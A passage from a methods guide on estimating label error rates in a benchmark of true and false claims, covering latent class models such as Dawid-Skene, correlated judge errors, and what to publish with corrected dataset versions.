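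When reviewers recheck the items that either detector flagged, they remove 48 false claims, and both detectors then have a measured rate of 2.0 percent. If someone later tests a third detector, reviewers have to check any items that only it flags. If this removes more false claims, the builder has to recalculate the first two detectors' scores.

### Estimating error rates without a perfect reference

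When no stricter method is available for checking labels, error rates can still be estimated from imperfect classifications alone. Walter and Irwig review ways to do this in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. A latent class model treats the truth about each item as a hidden category, which is inferred from the pattern of agreement among judges.

Dawid and Skene published an influential method of this kind in 1979. Applied to claims, it works as follows:

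1. Give each claim a provisional label, such as the majority verdict.
2. Compare each judge's verdicts with these labels to estimate how often that judge accepts false claims and rejects true ones.
3. Recalculate the probability that each claim is true, giving more weight to the judges who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests can be enough if researchers use them on two populations with different rates of disease. Two tests have four possible combinations of results, and because the shares add up to 1, each population provides three independent numbers. Two populations provide enough numbers to solve for six unknowns: the share of sick people in each population and the T and F of each test. A builder could similarly ask two reviewers to judge one set of claims from textbooks and another from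 viral posts. Each reviewer's error rates would need to be the same on both sets, which is doubtful if the viral claims are harder to check.

Both methods, in their basic form, assume that judges' mistakes are independent of one another, given whether the claim is true. Hawkins and colleagues call this "a highly questionable assumption in most cases". One reason, according to the FDA's 2003 draft guidance, is that manufacturers often design a new test to measure the same substance as the old one. Judges of surprising claims may similarly share a misconception.

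Suppose three judges review 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true and 50 are false. All three accept every true claim and reject the same 20 false ones, but a shared misconception leads them to accept the other 30. The data contain 980 claims that everyone accepted and 20 that everyone rejected. A latent class model that assumes independent errors would estimate that 2 percent of the claims are false and that the judges' error rate is zero. It would fit the data perfectly, even though 5 percent of the claims are false and each judge accepted 60 percent of the false ones.

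If most judges gave the intuitive wrong answers to the Monty Hall problem and similar puzzles, the method would treat those answers as correct and give less weight to any judge who answered correctly.

Newer models allow judges' mistakes to be correlated, but fitting them requires more information. Three judges and one set of claims supply seven independent numbers, and the basic model already has seven unknowns (e and two error rates for each judge). Adding a correlation creates an eighth unknown, so the data alone can't determine them all. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates, and it recommends reporting results for several models. Latent class methods can still help a builder find careless reviewers, but detecting a shared misconception requires evidence other than the judges' verdicts.

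### What to publish with the dataset

Users of the dataset need enough information to repeat these calculations. For each item, the builder should publish the exact wording, the evidence, and the dates of the last and next checks. The table shows what the builder should publish about the dataset as a whole, using the example of the 1,000 claims. The numbers of candidates and exclusions are also invented.

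| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidates and exclusions | 1,600 candidates: 380 failed certification, 220 contested and kept separately, 1,000 accepted |
| Audit | All 59 flagged items and a random 300 of the 941 unflagged ones, with 40 and 3 found false and none undecided |
| Label error rate | 4.9% (4.3–6.4%) before corrections |
| Original score | 59 of 1,000 flagged (5.9%) |
| Corrected score | F = 2.0% (1.3–3.1% for similar claims) |
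| Version | 1.1, with 43 false claims removed and 957 items left |

The FDA recommends giving results as fractions as well as percentages, with confidence intervals, and accounting for everything that was left out of the analysis. The original score should be reported next to the corrected one, because the correction depends on the reviewers' judgement. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* keeps the original scores for a test of fluid from infected joints. It reports what further testing found when the panel and the comparison method disagreed, but doesn't use those findings to recalculate the panel's performance.

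Version 1.1 in the example still contains errors. Reviewers haven't examined 641 of the unflagged items, and at the rate found in the sample, about 6 of them are false. The builder should publish this estimate with the new version so that nobody assumes its e is zero.

Each later correction should create a new numbered version with a list of the changed items. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, but builders can recalculate all the old scores without rerunning the detectors if they save each detector's verdict on every item, not just the contested claims. Guo found that scoring models against corrected answers for part of ImageNet-Hard changed the best model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, but moved some of the top ten models by up to two places in the ranking.

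Corrections suggested by users can bias the dataset. Developers have a reason to look for errors among the items their own detector flagged, but little reason to report false claims that it accepted. If the builder corrects only the reported items, the dataset will gradually favour the detectors whose developers report the most errors. Before releasing each new version, the builder should therefore recheck the items that other detectors flagged and a new random sample of the rest.
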